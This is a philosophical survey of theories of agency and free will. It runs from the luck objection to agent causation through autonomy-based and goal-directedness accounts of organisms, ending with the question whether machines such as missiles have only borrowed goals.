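Van Inwagen thinks that free will requires an open future, but he also doubts that an open future gives anyone control. He imagines that Alice has strong reasons both to lie and to tell the truth, and that she tells the truth. God then returns the universe to the moment before her decision thousands of times, letting it run again each time. If nothing before the decision determines it, Alice will lie in some of the replays, and the share in which she tells the truth might settle at, say, 30 per cent.

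Lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame describe replays of Alice's decision whether to lie, each starting from exactly the same conditions as the original. Just before the 5,087th replay, it seems random whether she will lie. Since the conditions are the same, the original decision must have been random too, and Alice has no control over something random. It doesn't seem to help to say that Alice, and not her reasons, causes the brain event that leads to the lie or to the truth. Which event she causes still varies from replay to replay, and nothing that happens beforehand explains the variation.

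The argument depends less on the settled proportion than it might seem. Pruss (2022), in *The replay argument against agential control*, notes that a very long series of replays could turn out in three ways, and a settled proportion is only one of them. If Alice told the truth every time, we would suspect that something had determined her choice beforehand. If the proportion never settled, she would hardly seem to have more control than if it did. A settled proportion also fits the idea of character quite well, since a fairly honest person in Alice's position should tell the truth in most replays.

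The defender's main reply is that the outcomes differ because Alice exercises her power differently, so the difference isn't just luck. "Random" might mean that nothing earlier fixes the outcome or that nobody controls it. The argument moves from the first meaning to the second, which assumes that control has to come from something before the decision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, agent-causal theories give the reply some support because they capture the common beliefs that a free choice leaves several options open and that the person determines which one to take.

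Shabo presses the objection differently in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, arguing that believers in undetermined free action cannot plausibly distinguish such actions from openly randomised outcomes, which nobody would count as exercises of free will. An agent-causal theorist will say that Alice causes her decision but not the result of a random draw. This difference is real if agent causation exists, but the objector finds agent causation itself obscure.

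Agent causation is less obscure if all causation is fundamentally causation by substances, as some philosophers now hold. On this view, the water itself dissolves the sugar, rather than an event in the water, and agents are no exception in nature. But an electron might also be an undetermined source of what it does, and nobody thinks that an electron acts freely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a free agent may differ from an electron in having purposes, not in being an ultimate source. This would concede a lot to the rival conception of agency, which starts from acting for an end.

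Van Inwagen concludes that free will is a mystery. He believes there are good arguments that it is incompatible with determinism and good arguments that it is incompatible with indeterminism, and that nobody has found a very plausible flaw in either set.

### Being the source of one's own character

In a 1994 article, Galen Strawson argues that nobody can be ultimately responsible for an action, whether or not determinism is true. When people act for reasons, they do what they do because of the way they are, including their values and character. To be ultimately responsible for the action, they would have to be responsible for being that way. They would therefore have to have chosen to be that way, and they could only have made that choice using values they already had. They would have to be responsible for those earlier values too, and so on without end. But a human life has a beginning,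 so the series must stop at something the person didn't choose.

Kant accepted much of this demand. In a later book on religion, he wrote that human beings must make themselves whatever they are in a moral sense, good or evil. He placed this choice of character outside time, which avoided an endless series of earlier choices. But it is very hard to understand how someone could choose a whole character without already having some basis for the choice.

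Reid offers a better solution in his reply to an ancient author who praised the Roman statesman Cato as good because he could not be otherwise. Reid objected that, taken strictly, this praises Cato's constitution, which was no more Cato's own work than his existence was. Chisholm takes Reid to mean that Cato had the power to do wrong but did only good. If so, Cato's character didn't determine what he did, and he could be the source of his good deeds without having made his character.

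This answers Strawson only by making the luck objection harder to meet. Alice has the same character in the replays where she lies and in those where she tells the truth, so her character does not explain why she does one rather than the other. If it did, Strawson would ask where she got that character. A defender of agent causation has to say that Alice's own act of settling whether to lie needs no further basis in the way she is.

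Robert Kane tries to stop the regress at self-forming actions, which are undetermined choices that people make when their motives conflict and that shape the character behind later choices. A person can then be responsible for an action that follows inevitably from their character, if earlier self-forming actions helped to produce that character. But the character behind the first self-forming actions was not shaped by any earlier ones. Alfred Mele suggests that responsibility begins very small and accumulates. A young boy who decides not to snatch his sister's toy may deserve a little credit, even though there was a chance he would decide to snatch it. As he grows up, his choices gradually change the odds of his later ones. This seems a realistic account of how people become responsible, but it does not make the boy the ultimate source of his actions, which is what Strawson was asking about.

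### From "uncaused" to "not fully determined"

Chisholm's version of the theory is the closest to the original conception, because in it no event causes the brain event that begins a free action. But he allows that our desires necessitate what we do, perhaps more often than not, so people would be unmoved movers only some of the time. That may be acceptable in a theory of responsibility, but as a theory of agency in general, his account would leave out most of what people do on purpose.

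Chisholm also tries to explain how a motive might, in Leibniz's phrase, "incline without necessitating". He describes an official who would never ask for a bribe but could not resist keeping $10,000 that he saw someone leaving behind his garage. The official can resist making the bribe happen but can't resist letting it happen, so Chisholm concludes that his motive inclines him without necessitating. But the example combines a temptation the official can resist with another that he can't, so it doesn't explain how a motive could favour one choice while leaving that same choice open.

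O'Connor says in *Agent causation* that human beings are better described as "not wholly moved movers" than as unmoved ones. On his theory, a free decision consists in the agent's causing an intention, such as the intention to go into a friend's room to fetch a pair of glasses. An earlier desire for the glasses explains the decision if the intention is to satisfy that desire, even though the desire didn't cause it. Critics reply that explanations of this kind usually require a causal contribution. For example, the dryness of some brush explains why lightning started a fire there only if the dryness helped to cause the fire. Botham, who follows O'Connor and Chisholm, allows other things to contribute causally to a free act but holds that none of them efficiently causes it.

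On Clarke's joint theory, Alice and her recognition of her reasons both cause her decision, though the recognition does not determine it. This lets reasons explain actions in the ordinary way, but Michael McKenna and Derk Pereboom have asked why the two causes always match. Nothing about the agent as a substance explains why its propensities to cause an act should fit those of the reasons, so Clarke has to rely on a basic law of nature that links them. McKay compares this to finding that fuel, oxygen and heat always turned up together.

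Kane, Mele and Christopher Franklin offer replies that don't require the agent to have a separate causal power. Franklin holds that a desire for money can explain a decision to steal if it made that decision more probable, just as a desire to act rightly would have explained the opposite decision. These are event-causal theories, which differ from the standard theory of action mainly by requiring that the mental causes leave the outcome open.

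An everyday example gives good reason to give up the demand that action be uncaused. Tony goes to the shop and buys chocolate cake because his wife asked him to. He wouldn't have gone if she hadn't asked, and he would have bought carrot cake if she had asked for that, so her request appears to be a cause of his action. Justin Capes, whose work the example draws on, argues that an agent could still have avoided an action with causes of this kind, provided that the causes don't determine it.

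O'Connor and Clarke keep the claims that the past leaves more than one act possible and that the agent as a whole settles which one happens. Event-causal theorists keep only the first. Murray, in *O'Connor's argument for indeterminism*, argues that O'Connor secures even this openness by stipulation and that his argument for it begs the question. Steward, who extends the power of settling to many animals, needs the same openness in their case. Whether this openness exists is partly an empirical question. Quantum theory has both deterministic and indeterministic interpretations, and any indeterminism would have to occur in the brain at the time of a decision. Neuroscience currently offers little evidence either way on whether it does.

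## Agency as the organisation of a self-maintaining system

Hooker and the philosopher Wayne Christensen, building on work by Mark Bickhard, developed a theory in which an agent is a system that keeps itself in existence by managing its exchanges with its surroundings. A system can do this whether or not determinism is true. A discovery that earlier events determine everything in the brain would therefore make little difference to the theory, whereas Chisholm and O'Connor would have to conclude that nobody acts freely. The theory starts from physics, with the question of why some organised things last.

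### The candle and the cell

An atom lasts because breaking it up takes energy, and it would last even if it were sealed off from everything else. A candle flame goes out under a glass because it lasts only while oxygen and fuel reach it and waste gases leave. Bickhard (2016), in *Inter- and En- activism*, uses this contrast to distinguish things that remain stable at thermodynamic equilibrium from things that can exist only far from it. At equilibrium, no difference of temperature or concentration is left to drive any change. Living things, like the flame, can exist only far from equilibrium. By the second law of thermodynamics, every process turns some ordered energy, such as the energy in food, into disordered heat, so an organism has to keep taking in ordered energy and getting rid of waste.

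Bickhard calls a candle flame self-maintaining because it helps to supply its own fuel and oxygen. But when the wax runs low, the flame has no other process to switch to. A bacterium can switch from swimming in a straight line to tumbling when continuing would harm it, so it remains self-maintaining when its situation changes. Bickhard calls this recursive self-maintenance.

In this theory, a flexible system has more than one process available and switches between them according to its circumstances. It can do this even if earlier events cause every switch.

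Some systems, such as tornadoes, fall between the flame and the bacterium. A tornado's winds form a pattern that helps to maintain itself, and they can destroy a town. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) still declines to call a tornado a full agent, because it adapts very little and leaves nothing behind that could reproduce it. He thinks the line between such patterns and organisms isn't sharp, as one would expect if agency developed from chemistry by small steps.

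### Biological autonomy and its two cycles

Hooker calls what the cell has and the flame lacks "autonomy". The word usually describes people or states that govern themselves, but he wants a sense that applies to a single cell and can be extended to more complex systems. He defines a system's autonomy as its internally organised capacity to obtain ordered energy from its environment, to use that energy to replace worn-out parts and to repair or avoid damage, and to sustain the processes that do this.

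Two cycles make up this capacity. A rabbit's metabolic cycle runs inside its body, where cells use up nutrients, suffer damage, and then restock and repair themselves. Its environmental cycle runs through the field, where the rabbit gets hungry, searches for grass, eats until it is full, uses up the food and gets hungry again. Each cycle depends on the other. The rabbit has to find digestible food before its reserves run out, and its metabolism has to rebuild the muscles and eyes it uses to search.

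Hooker illustrates how tightly this organisation binds a system together by comparing a cell with a crystal. If someone splits a crystal, the result is two crystals of the same kind. Cutting a cell in two doesn't usually produce two cells, because the thousands of reactions that rebuild the cell depend on one another. He uses this wholeness to answer the complaint that an agent is just a place where causes meet. A receptor on the cell's surface detects the sugar, but the receptor exists and works only as part of the cycle that rebuilds the whole cell, so he credits the action to the cell. (He and a colleague, Skewes, took up what this implies for the causes of action.)

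He also ascribes a will to the cell, defining a will as the capacity to do work for the sake of the self that does it. A cell does such work when it opens a channel in its membrane to let a chemical through. This definition leaves out almost everything people have meant by the word, including choosing, so it is better to read him as claiming that a cell has something from which a will could later develop.

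Hooker counts many business firms, cities and nations as autonomous, since a firm, for example, can use what it earns to replace its staff and equipment. He excludes hearts, swamps, tennis clubs and all the robots of his day. But he also says that autonomy picks out all and only living individuals, which would mean that some firms are alive. Anyone who finds that absurd has to either narrow Hooker's definition of autonomy or accept that it covers some things that are not alive.

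### Closure of constraints

A cell needs constraints as well as energy to rebuild itself. A constraint, in this sense, is a structure that channels a process without being used up in it. Petrol burning in the open only heats the air, but the walls of an engine cylinder leave the hot gas only one way to expand, so it pushes a piston. A cell's membrane is also a constraint, and so is an enzyme that speeds up a reaction. Constraints wear out over longer periods, and rebuilding them takes work, which itself requires constraints. Hooker calls this circle a work-constraint cycle, a term he takes from the biologist Stuart Kauffman.

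A system has closure of constraints when its constraints form a network in which each depends on at least one other for its continued existence, and at least one other depends on it. For example, the heart drives blood through the vessels, the vessels direct some of that blood to the lungs, and the lungs supply the oxygen that keeps the heart muscle alive. The cylinder in an engine guides the burning gas, but it is not part of such a network because nothing in the engine rebuilds it, and a mechanic has to replace it when it cracks.

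Philosophers and biologists use "closure" to describe how the parts of an autonomous system depend on one another, and they insist that the system also depends on its surroundings. Because every part decays, the system must keep replacing its parts, and it can get the energy and materials for this only from outside. A plant needs the sun to live, for example, but the sun isn't part of the plant because it would carry on shining if the plant died. A system can therefore be autonomous in this sense while depending on its environment at every moment, and the more actively it maintains itself, the more it usually has to take in.

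### Closure and openness

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela gave the best-known earlier account of this kind in the 1970s. They called a system autopoietic, or self-producing, if its processes produce the components that keep those processes going. In a cell, for example, chemical reactions make the membrane, which holds the reacting chemicals together.

Hooker accepts that living things regenerate themselves in cycles but thinks this theory has the wrong emphasis. Maturana looked in animals and plants for the closed organisation of the cell on a larger scale, but animals have in some ways become less self-sufficient than cells. Carnivores take in complex molecules built by other organisms, and people must get some amino acids from food because their bodies cannot make them. In return, animals can do much more: they migrate to follow their food or dig holes to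 hide in, they send extra blood to their muscles when they run, and their skin thickens where something keeps rubbing it. Hooker calls this the mastery of "increased interactive openness". An organism still has to complete its cycles, but which cycles it completes depends on what it has learned or evolved to do, such as living on meat.

Bickhard makes a similar criticism by contrasting autonomy despite an environment with autonomy within one. He objects that the definition of autopoiesis leaves out the flow of energy on which a living thing depends. The definition is also all-or-nothing, since a system either produces itself or doesn't, so it can't account for an animal getting better at staying alive. Ezequiel Di Paolo, who works in the tradition Varela founded, had already pointed out that a system might produce itself in steady conditions but be unable to adjust when they changed. He therefore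 added the requirement of adaptivity, the capacity to change in ways that deal with such disturbances. Bickhard considers this an ad hoc repair because Di Paolo defines adaptivity by what it achieves and doesn't derive it from how the system works.

The dispute is partly about emphasis, since each side accepts that organisms need both closed cycles and interaction with their environment. Hooker also concedes that biologists have not settled how much closure matters for cognition. But the choice of emphasis matters for a theory of agency, because closure is either present or absent in a network, while openness comes in degrees. The claim that a cheetah is more of an agent than a bacterium therefore has to rest on openness.

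### The adaptive envelope

Hooker calls an organism adapted if its traits allow it to maintain itself where it lives, and adaptable, or "adaptive", to the extent that it can alter those traits to maintain itself in a wider range of conditions. The alterations have to fit together. Someone who breaks into a run needs a faster heartbeat, more blood in the leg muscles and quicker adjustments of balance, and any one of these changes without the others would be useless or harmful.

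The adaptive envelope is the set of ranges over which an organism can vary its traits together and still maintain itself. Hooker says that an organism's adaptability is "some measure" of this set, without choosing one. The choice matters because measuring size alone would give odd results. A tardigrade, a tiny animal that lives in damp moss, can survive drought by drying out and almost stopping its metabolism. This coordinated change of traits greatly extends the conditions it can live through, yet a dried-out tardigrade does nothing. A wide envelope therefore shows that an organism can survive many conditions, but not whether it does so by acting. To address that question, Hooker turns to anticipation.

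### Anticipation in a bacterium, a frog and a cheetah

Hooker uses "anticipate" to mean acting now in relation to something in the future. He adapts the idea from the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who held that a step in a sequence anticipates the outcome if it occurs only because it belongs to a sequence that produces that outcome. Even a polymer would anticipate by that standard, so Hooker applies the idea only to autonomous systems.

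An organism's ability to anticipate has three dimensions. Its time window is how much of the past and future its present behaviour takes into account. The articulation of its norms is how finely it can tell success from failure, and whether it can acquire new standards. The reach of its regulation is how complex a pattern it can detect and use to adjust its behaviour.

A bacterium scores low on all three. Its time window is a few seconds, just long enough to register whether the sugar concentration has risen or fallen. As Barandiaran and colleagues point out, it cannot detect that it is travelling through space and registers only one changing quantity. The only standard for its behaviour is whether it stays alive, and it regulates only how soon it tumbles.

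A frog can see a fly before touching it, and Hooker regards perception at a distance as the root form of anticipation because it lets an animal learn about things it has yet to meet. Like other animals, the frog also has signals that stand in for survival. Hunger starts the search for food long before the frog is in danger of starving, and fullness ends it. But the frog can regulate its behaviour only over short distances and times. In Hooker's example, it can recognise little as food beyond small flying objects nearby, whereas a bird can learn which insects visit which trees, at what time of day, in what season and after what weather.

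A cheetah cub has to learn to hunt. Suppose it runs at a gazelle from too far away, fails to catch it and stays hungry. After several failures it learns to get close before breaking cover. This new norm lets the cub keep creeping forward when hunger alone would have made it run. Its time window includes earlier hunts as well as the gazelle's next dodge, and its regulation covers the relations between its own movements, the available cover, and the speed and alertness of the prey. Getting better at noticing these things also helps it work out why a hunt failed, so it learns how to learn. Christensen called this self-directed anticipative learning. According to Hooker, a bumblebee has only part of it. The bee can learn which flowers are giving the most nectar, but it can't learn to expect them at a certain season or change the way it learns.

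These rankings are easy to accept for animals as different as a frog and a cheetah. They would be harder to make for a crow and an octopus, because Hooker gives no unit for any of the three dimensions and no rule for combining them. He thinks the dimensions evolved roughly together, but an animal could still be ahead on one and behind on another.

### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran and colleagues looked for conditions that any agent must meet, living or not. They were dissatisfied with existing definitions because these rely on words like "perceive" and "act", which need explaining as much as "agent" does. A well-known textbook, for example, describes an agent as anything that perceives through sensors and acts through effectors. Barandiaran and colleagues instead propose three conditions that are necessary and together sufficient for agency.

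Individuality requires that the system mark itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a workplace only because somebody finds it useful to group them. If every agent needed an observer to mark it off in this way, the observer would need another observer, and so on without end. A cell avoids the regress by continually rebuilding itself and its membrane. Christensen's later book project, *A Naturalist Theory of Agency*, likewise models the unity of an agent on biological individuality. But living things aren't always clear individuals. Bickhard doubts that there is any fact about how many individuals a field of crabgrass contains, since the grass spreads by runners, some of them alive and some rotting away. This is a problem for the individuality condition as a general account of life, though it matters less for animals that move about in one piece.

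Interactional asymmetry requires that the system, at least some of the time, adjust the terms of its exchange with the environment. Barandiaran and colleagues express this in three equations:

$dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)$

$dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)$

$\Delta p = H_T(S)$, where $p$ belongs to $Q$

Here S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. In the first two equations, agent and environment have the same role, because the change in each depends on both. The third equation distinguishes the agent from the environment, because over some period T the agent's own state changes p, one or more of the conditions in Q. The cliff diver changes p when she pushes off with her legs and goes from solid ground into free fall. The same push in a field would have been only a hop, so what she does also depends on conditions she didn't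 set.

One acknowledged limitation of the equations is that a modeller can often choose whether to treat a quantity, such as the angle of a bird's wing, as a condition of the exchange or as part of the bird's state. If the asymmetry appears under only one of these choices, it may be due more to the model than to the bird.

Barandiaran has since pointed out another asymmetry. A whispered word carries about a billionth of a joule but can lead millions of people to travel to another country, whereas pushing the same bodies there would take at least a billion joules. He takes this difference to show that the people move for reasons, with forces they generate themselves. The comparison isn't decisive, because a spark can burn down a forest, which doesn't act for reasons. A large response to a small trigger shows only that the energy was already there. The travellers differ from the forest because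 they direct their energy towards an end.

Directing behaviour towards an end involves the third condition, normativity, which requires the system to regulate its exchanges according to its own norm. Barandiaran and colleagues test all three conditions on five cases.

| Case | Is it an individual? | Is it the source of the interaction? | Does the interaction follow its own norm? | Is it an agent? |
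|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| A cell that water enters by osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if this benefits the cell | No |
| A person with a Parkinsonian tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A kitten that its mother warms | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A bacterium whose metabolism guides its swimming | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Being warm is good for the kitten by a standard that comes from its own body, but the mother does the warming, so the kitten benefits from an action that isn't its own. The bacterium's metabolism also matters to whether an action is its own. If a fixed circuit controlled the tumbling regardless of the cell's state, Barandiaran and colleagues would treat that circuit as an external constraint on the cell and not credit the cell as a whole with the movement.

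Under their full definition, an agent is a network of processes. Each process depends on at least one other, makes at least one other possible, and would run down if cut off from the rest. The network as a whole depends on its environment and adjusts its exchanges with that environment in ways that help to maintain some of its own processes. The processes can be chemical, but they could also be patterns of brain activity or social habits, as long as they sustain one another. In this respect the definition is more liberal than Hooker's, and it makes life sufficient but not necessary for agency.

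### How self-maintenance is supposed to produce norms

If the laws of nature don't distinguish success from failure, naturalists have to explain how things could go well or badly for a bacterium when nobody is judging.

Bickhard bases his explanation on the difference between an atom and a flame. An atom continues to exist without doing anything. A flame, like any system far from equilibrium, ends unless something maintains it, so it benefits from whatever contributes to its maintenance. Bickhard says that such a contribution serves a function for the system. A heart serves a function because it is now helping to keep an animal alive. According to a rival theory, the heart's function is whatever natural selection favoured hearts for in the past, but Bickhard thinks that this history only explains how the animal came to have a heart.

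Philosophers in this tradition also explain meaning in terms of function. *Towards the naturalization of agency based on an interactivist account of autonomy* (Arnellos, Spyrou and Darzentas, 2009) adopts John Collier's claims that there is no function without autonomy, no intentionality (the directedness of behaviour or thought towards something) without function, and no meaning without intentionality. Meaning then guides the organism's actions and so helps to preserve its autonomy. For instance, sugar is food only for an organism whose metabolism can use it, and because it is food, swimming towards it serves a purpose.

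Hooker explains everyday norms such as hunger and thirst as substitutes for the basic norm of survival, from which they get their authority. Hunger tracks a fall in blood sugar, which would eventually threaten the animal's life, and makes the animal look for food before that happens.

David Hume argued that no statement about what is the case entails a statement about what ought to be. A rabbit will die without grass, but it doesn't follow that it ought to eat. Bickhard replies that Hume's argument is unsound. A more modest reply is that these norms concern only what is good or bad for the rabbit. They don't give a farmer a reason to feed it or settle any moral question. This reply is enough for a theory of agency, which needs only a standard by which the rabbit's own behaviour can succeed or fail.

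If contributing to self-maintenance is enough for a function, then the rising air serves a function for a candle flame, and a draught from an open window is bad for it. Bickhard's definition allows the first claim, but hardly anyone believes that anything can be good or bad for a flame. Hooker can exclude the flame because it doesn't regulate itself. But then self-maintenance isn't enough to produce norms, which also depend largely on the capacity to respond differently when things go badly.

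This account also has difficulty with errors. A moth steers into a flame and dies. Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent's adjustments to help maintain some of its processes, and this one destroys them all. If the flight therefore doesn't count as an action, no action could fail this badly. The theory was meant to find the norm in the organisation of this moth, so it can't easily appeal to the fact that the same way of steering usually helps on other occasions or helps other moths. Bickhard has a better answer. He holds that any complex agent needs some internal indication of what it can do in its present situation, and that such indications can be false. For example, someone in a forest can't get a beer from the fridge, however clearly they expect to. If the moth's flight depends on a false indication, it is an action that failed. Biologists would have to determine whether anything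 in a moth's nervous system fits this description.

### Reproduction and self-sacrifice

Hooker's ultimate standard of success is "the continued persistence of the system as that individual". By this standard, some organisms seem to fail by doing what their kind normally does. Pacific salmon stop eating, swim upstream, spawn and die. A bacterium that divides leaves two cells, neither of which is more the original than the other. Hooker mentions cheetahs that stop hunting to protect their cubs as an example of how an animal can rearrange its norms, but he doesn't explain how a norm that leaves the mother with less food could derive from her own survival.

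A defender might reply that the behaviour maintains a larger system. When a honeybee worker stings a mammal, the barbed sting stays in the skin and the bee dies, but the colony survives and raises new workers. Hooker already counts some communities as autonomous, so he could say that the sting serves the colony's self-maintenance. This is convincing for bees, but it seems to make the colony the agent and the bee one of its parts. It is less convincing for salmon, which have no colony. One could treat parents and offspring as stages of a single organisation lasting many generations. A line of salmon persists because its members spawn, but the line itself doesn't search for food or repair damage, the activities that distinguished a cell from a candle.

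Human self-sacrifice suggests a different reply. Barandiaran and colleagues allow norms to come from psychological and cultural ways of life that sustain themselves, and they say that what threatens an agent need not threaten its existence. A prisoner on hunger strike might be maintaining her identity as a campaigner while harming her body. That description is plausible, but her identity will die with her if the strike continues for long enough. The reply also allows norms to arise rather easily. A smoking habit sustains itself by producing the craving that leads to the next cigarette, and it damages the smoker's lungs. The definition allows such organisations to overlap in one person, but it does not determine whether lighting the cigarette is a success or a failure.

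Hooker's substitute norms offer another possible solution. Once an animal has signals such as hunger, it can follow them even when they no longer serve its survival, as people do when they overeat. Parental care is harder to explain this way, because it probably never helped the parents to survive. The natural explanation is that ancestors who cared for their young left more descendants. But Hooker denies that a history of selection can determine what is functional for an organism, since the organism has no access to that history. He could still accept that selection explains why the cheetah has an urge to protect her cubs, and say that the urge itself now supplies the norm. The norm would then not depend on history, but it would no longer be connected with self-maintenance either.

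It seems more reasonable to give up the claim that every goal of an agent must serve its own survival. Some defenders of the theory already use the word "cognition" for behaviour whose purpose goes beyond self-preservation, and think it develops from simpler agency. On this view, self-maintenance explains how something capable of having goals came to exist. The salmon is an agent because it has spent years finding food, avoiding predators and repairing its body, and it uses the same abilities to get upstream. But its survival can't explain why spawning is its own goal, so something else must.

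## Agency as flexible pursuit of goals, and whose goals they must be

A salmon that meets a waterfall leaps at it, falls back, rests and leaps again. If a fallen tree blocks one channel, the fish tries another. An observer can tell that it is trying to get upstream without knowing how its metabolism works or that spawning will kill it. Some naturalists conclude that a theory of agency should begin with behaviour like this and leave self-maintenance for later. On their view, a system has a goal if it would reach the same end under many different conditions, taking whatever route they required.

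### Feedback and early definitions of purpose

The modern version of this view goes back to a 1943 paper, "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology", by the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow. Wiener and Bigelow had been working on aiming anti-aircraft guns, and the three wanted to describe purpose using only a system's inputs and outputs. They called behaviour purposeful if an observer could interpret it as heading for a final condition in which the system reaches a definite relation to another object. A homing torpedo behaves purposefully because its course ends at a ship, whereas a clock doesn't because its hands have no final position to reach.

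They paid most attention to negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal controls what the system does next. The torpedo keeps correcting its course as the ship moves. A snake's strike at a frog also has a goal, but they considered it too fast to correct once it has begun. A cat chasing a mouse corrects its course and also anticipates, running towards where the mouse is about to be. They reserved the word "teleological" for behaviour controlled by feedback. The word had referred to final causes, but they applied it to a mechanism in which every step has an efficient cause, which fits Hobbes's view that final causes are really efficient causes.

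Their definition had trouble with goals that don't exist. In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler pointed out that a cat may crouch in front of a mousehole when there is no mouse inside. Its behaviour can't end in a relation to a mouse, and no signals from a mouse can guide it. The natural remedy is to define the goal by what the cat would do if a mouse came out, such as pounce.

Gerd Sommerhoff had already moved in this direction in *Analytical Biology* (1950). Suppose a gun tracks an aeroplane. The plane's course at one moment, $c$, affects both where the plane will be a few seconds later, $E(c)$, and where the gun will point, $R(c)$. Let $F$ be zero when the shell hits and some other number when it misses. In simplified form, Sommerhoff's condition for the gun to be aiming at the plane is that, over some range of courses,

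$F(E(c), R(c)) = 0$, and

$F(E(c), R(c')) \neq 0$ whenever $c$ and $c'$ differ.

The first line means that the gun hits the plane whichever of these courses the plane takes. The second means that the gun would have missed if it had pointed where a different course required. A weapon that destroys everything within a mile doesn't qualify, because it would hit the plane wherever it pointed. The width of the range of courses gives a rough measure of how well the gun can pursue its target.

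A marble in a bowl also seems to have a goal, since it returns to the bottom from wherever somebody pushes it. Ernest Nagel excluded it by requiring that the parts of a process that compensate for one another be able to vary independently. The marble fails this requirement because its distance from the bottom fixes the force that brings it back. The regulation of water in a person's blood meets it, because a kidney could fail to respond to a change in the amount of water. Water stays near 90 per cent of the plasma because the kidneys remove some when there is too much and the muscles release some when there is too little.

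### What the cheetah would have done

A cheetah chasing a gazelle turns left when the gazelle jumps left. If the gazelle had gone right or run straight on, the cheetah would have followed it. Fulda uses counterfactuals like these, statements about what would have happened in other circumstances, to explain what it is to have a goal. He distinguishes persistence, the ability to reach a goal by keeping to a course despite disturbance, from plasticity, the ability to reach it by changing course. The cheetah shows persistence when it stumbles on a stone and carries on after the gazelle, and plasticity when it swerves.

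Suppose that a system S does φ in order to attain a goal ψ. On Fulda's account, two further statements must be true of it, other things being equal:

1. If attaining ψ had required φ* instead of φ, S would have done φ*.
2. If S had had a different goal, ψ*, S would have done what ψ* required.

For the cheetah, φ is turning left and φ* is turning right. The second statement might concern a cheetah that had just eaten and wanted only to reach shade. A researcher could test the first statement by dragging a lure along different paths, and the second by feeding the cheetah beforehand.

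Fulda thinks these facts support a kind of explanation that a description of the mechanism leaves out. The cheetah's nerves and muscles explain how it turned. If the gazelle had gone right, different nerve signals would have produced a different turn, but the cheetah would again have done what catching the gazelle required. Fulda calls this relation between goal and means "hypothetical necessity", a term from Aristotle, and denies that it is causal. The later capture, which may never happen, doesn't cause the turn. The relation also sets a standard, because a cheetah that turned right when the gazelle went left would be making a mistake.

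Unlike the replays of Alice's decision, these counterfactuals change the circumstances, so a cheetah in a deterministic world could satisfy all of them.

### Repertoires and affordances

The philosopher Denis Walsh built a theory of organisms on this idea in *Organisms, Agency, and Evolution* (2015). On his ecological account, which Fulda shares, an agent has a repertoire of possible behaviours and pursues its goals by biasing that repertoire in response to affordances. "Affordance" is the psychologist James Gibson's word for what an organism's surroundings offer it, and here it covers anything that helps or hinders the organism's pursuit of a goal. A bacterium's repertoire consists mainly of running and tumbling. Glucose is an affordance for the bacterium because it can digest glucose, and a rising concentration biases it towards longer runs.

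The three terms depend on one another. A goal is an end that a system tends to reach by biasing its repertoire in response to affordances, and an affordance is whatever helps or hinders the system's efforts to reach that end. Fulda accepts this circle because he thinks the basic terms of a theory often get their meaning from each other. The pattern can also seem to turn up almost anywhere, which is less welcome. Fulda finds it in white blood cells that chase bacteria, which seems right. He also finds it in protein folding, but a chain of amino acids settling into a low-energy shape is much more like Nagel's marble than like a cheetah.

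In *The Ontology of Organismic Agency*, Desmond and Huneman try to exclude such cases by requiring that the agent itself be a cause of reaching its goal, which the marble is not. They concede that philosophers disagree about what this requirement means. Some have argued, for instance, that self-propelled oil droplets are agents.

### An experiment on a single cell

Fulda's evidence that goal-directedness doesn't require a brain includes an experiment on *Stentor roeseli*, a trumpet-shaped single cell that lives in fresh water. It anchors itself to a surface and sweeps food into its mouth with tiny hairs called cilia.

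Biologists have argued about the behaviour of single-celled organisms for more than a century. *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* recounts that the physiologist Jacques Loeb explained their movements as tropisms, which are reactions to a force such as light falling on them unevenly. The zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings looked instead for mechanisms inside the cell that connect sensing with movement. In 1906 he reported that *Stentor* tried one response after another when he repeatedly squirted an irritating powder at it. Later experimenters failed to reproduce his result, but they had used a different species, which spends more of its time swimming.

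Joseph Dexter, Sudhakaran Prabakaran and Jeremy Gunawardena repeated the experiment in 2019 with the right species. They aimed tiny plastic beads at anchored cells and filmed what happened. The cells had four main ways of avoiding the beads, which tended to come in this order:

1. The cell bends away from the beads.
2. It changes the beating of its cilia, which can drive the beads away from its mouth.
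3. It contracts towards the point where it is anchored.
4. It lets go of the surface and swims off.

Individual cells varied a great deal, but the order was not random. The choice between contracting and letting go, however, appeared random, with a probability of about one half for each.

The result counts against a simple tropism, since the same beads produce different responses depending on what has already happened. It also looks like persistence and plasticity, because the cell keeps trying to get clear of the beads and changes its means. The order makes sense too, since bending takes little effort and letting go means losing a feeding place. But a fixed routine could produce the same sequence by moving on to the next response whenever the irritation continued. An experimenter could test whether the cell would do whatever its situation required by arranging for only one response to work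 and seeing whether the cells came to use it sooner. *Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists* reports evidence that *Stentor* can learn to ignore a harmless touch, so its responses do change with experience, though biologists do not yet understand most of the mechanisms.

### Missiles, thermostats and borrowed goals

A guided missile chasing a fighter plane satisfies the same counterfactuals as the cheetah. If the plane banks left, the missile follows it, and if the plane had banked right, the missile would have gone right. A thermostat satisfies them too, over a much narrower range. This didn't trouble Rosenblueth and his colleagues, who wanted to describe machines and animals in the same terms. But most people who want a theory of agency don't think a missile acts, so for them it is a problem.

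Their usual answer is that machines have only derived goals. An engineer or a user chose the missile's target and the thermostat's temperature, whereas an organism's intrinsic goals come from the organism itself. Fulda reserves the word "agent" for systems with intrinsic goals. But his own account makes it hard to see the difference. He writes that a bacterium's goals are intrinsic because they are "immanent to its gross ecological dynamics", meaning present in the overall pattern of its dealings with its surroundings. The missile's goal is present in the pattern of its flight in the same way. It would go on chasing the plane even if everyone who built it died while it was in the air.

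The distinction therefore has to rest on something besides present behaviour. History is the obvious candidate, but organisms have a history too. Desmond and Huneman ask why stags want access to mates, and the most plausible answer they find is that stags which didn't compete for mates left no offspring. They also quote the biologist Ernst Mayr, who wrote in 1961 that an individual's actions, so far as they depend on its genetic code, are no more and no less purposive than those of a suitably programmed computer.

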